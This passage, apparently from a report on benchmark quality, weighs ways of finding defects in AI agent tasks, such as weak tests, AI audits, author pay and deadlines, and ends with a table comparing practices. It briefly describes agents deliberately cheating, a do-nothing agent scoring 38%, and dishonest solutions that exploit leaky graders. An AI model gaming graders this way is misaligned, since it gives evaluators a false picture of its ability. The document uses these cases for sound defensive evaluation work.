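Weak tests may be the most worrying fault that automated checks miss. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers named tests that check too little as the main fault more than twice as often as AI agents did. Terminal-Bench 2.0's developers had an agent try to cheat on every task, but a later AI audit by Gabor found tasks with inadequate tests.

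None of these tests compares the defects an auditor misses with the tasks the same model fails, so the size of the overlap is unknown. One way to measure it would be to plant in some tasks the kinds of errors that models commonly make.

### Whether buyers can leave authors' conditions alone

If an audit costs less than a dollar, a benchmark's buyer might prefer to keep the piece rate and short deadlines and let software find the defects. This could work well in one respect, because authors have more reason to be careful when their mistakes are more likely to be caught.

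In the earlier example, an author earned $600 per accepted task, and an extra hour of checking paid off only if the owner caught more than two-thirds of defects. Reviewers caught half. If an auditor agent catches two-thirds of the defects they miss, together they catch 83%. The author then earns about $79 an hour with the extra check and $75 without it. But if the auditor catches only a third of the defects reviewers miss, because it tends to overlook the same things, the author earns $80 an hour either way.

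The price of the audit is also only a small part of its total cost. An author who spends an unpaid half hour answering a false alarm loses about $40 at these rates, and many false alarms would add to the time pressure the buyer hoped to ignore. Tu and colleagues sorted through the 272 unmatched BixBench findings from their five models in less than an hour, so a knowledgeable person on the owner's side could screen out most false alarms before they reach the authors. Someone must then repair the real defects, which took engineers hundreds of hours on SWE-Bench Pro.

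Authors who can run the auditor themselves may also revise a task until the auditor flags no more problems. This would fix many real faults, but it might also encourage them to add so much detail that the instruction gives away the solution, as some of SWE-Bench Pro's lists of requirements did.

Simple automated checks can therefore do some of the careful work that poor conditions discourage, such as running the solution in a clean container. They are a less reliable substitute for the time an expert needs to work out whether an answer is right. The developer of the Beam model used its checks to find recurring problems and worked with vendors to improve the tasks they supplied. A benchmark owner could compare defects across authors, fees and deadlines, and change the conditions that seem to cause the most defects.

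### The practices compared

The last column below rates the evidence that each practice finds real defects in agent tasks. The costs are only a rough guide because tasks differ greatly in size.

| Practice | Defects it catches | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a draft before building | Vague ideas, unworkable grading plans | A short review | Weak: no measured effect |
| Run the reference solution in a clean container | Unsolvable tasks, missing software | Mostly machine time | Strong: failed on 14 of 125 Terminal-Bench 3 submissions that no agent had passed |
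| Run a do-nothing agent | Graders that reward inaction | Mostly machine time | Strong: scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks |
| Try a different correct solution | Graders that are too strict | Up to as long as the first solution took | Weak: used on 35 ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks, effect not measured |
| Try damaged or dishonest solutions | Leaky tasks | Machine time, plus a person to check the results | Moderate: exposed 6 of 33 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks |
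| AI audit of the files | Conflicts between instruction, solution and grader | About $0.10 to $0.80 per task, plus time to review findings | Moderate: found 54% to 83% of known issues |
| AI audit with recordings | The same conflicts, plus faults that appear in use | As above, plus agent runs | Moderate: found 14 of 21 known issues on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| Check that stronger models score higher | Benchmarks that are too easy or have a badly broken grader | About 480 agent runs per round for *Benchmark Factory* | Moderate for whole benchmarks, weak for single tasks |
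| People read the task | Unclear wording, visibly unfair tests | Three hours per task on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Moderate: removed many bad tasks from SWE-bench, but at least 16% of those kept had serious faults |
| Independent solve | Missing information, wrong answers | An average of 1.4 hours per APEX-Agents task, far more for long tasks | Moderate: found problems in 10% of tasks that had passed review |
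| People read agents' attempts | Correct work that fails, tricks that succeed | Agent runs, plus reviewers' time | Moderate: found broken tasks that earlier AI and human reviews of Harbor-Index had passed |
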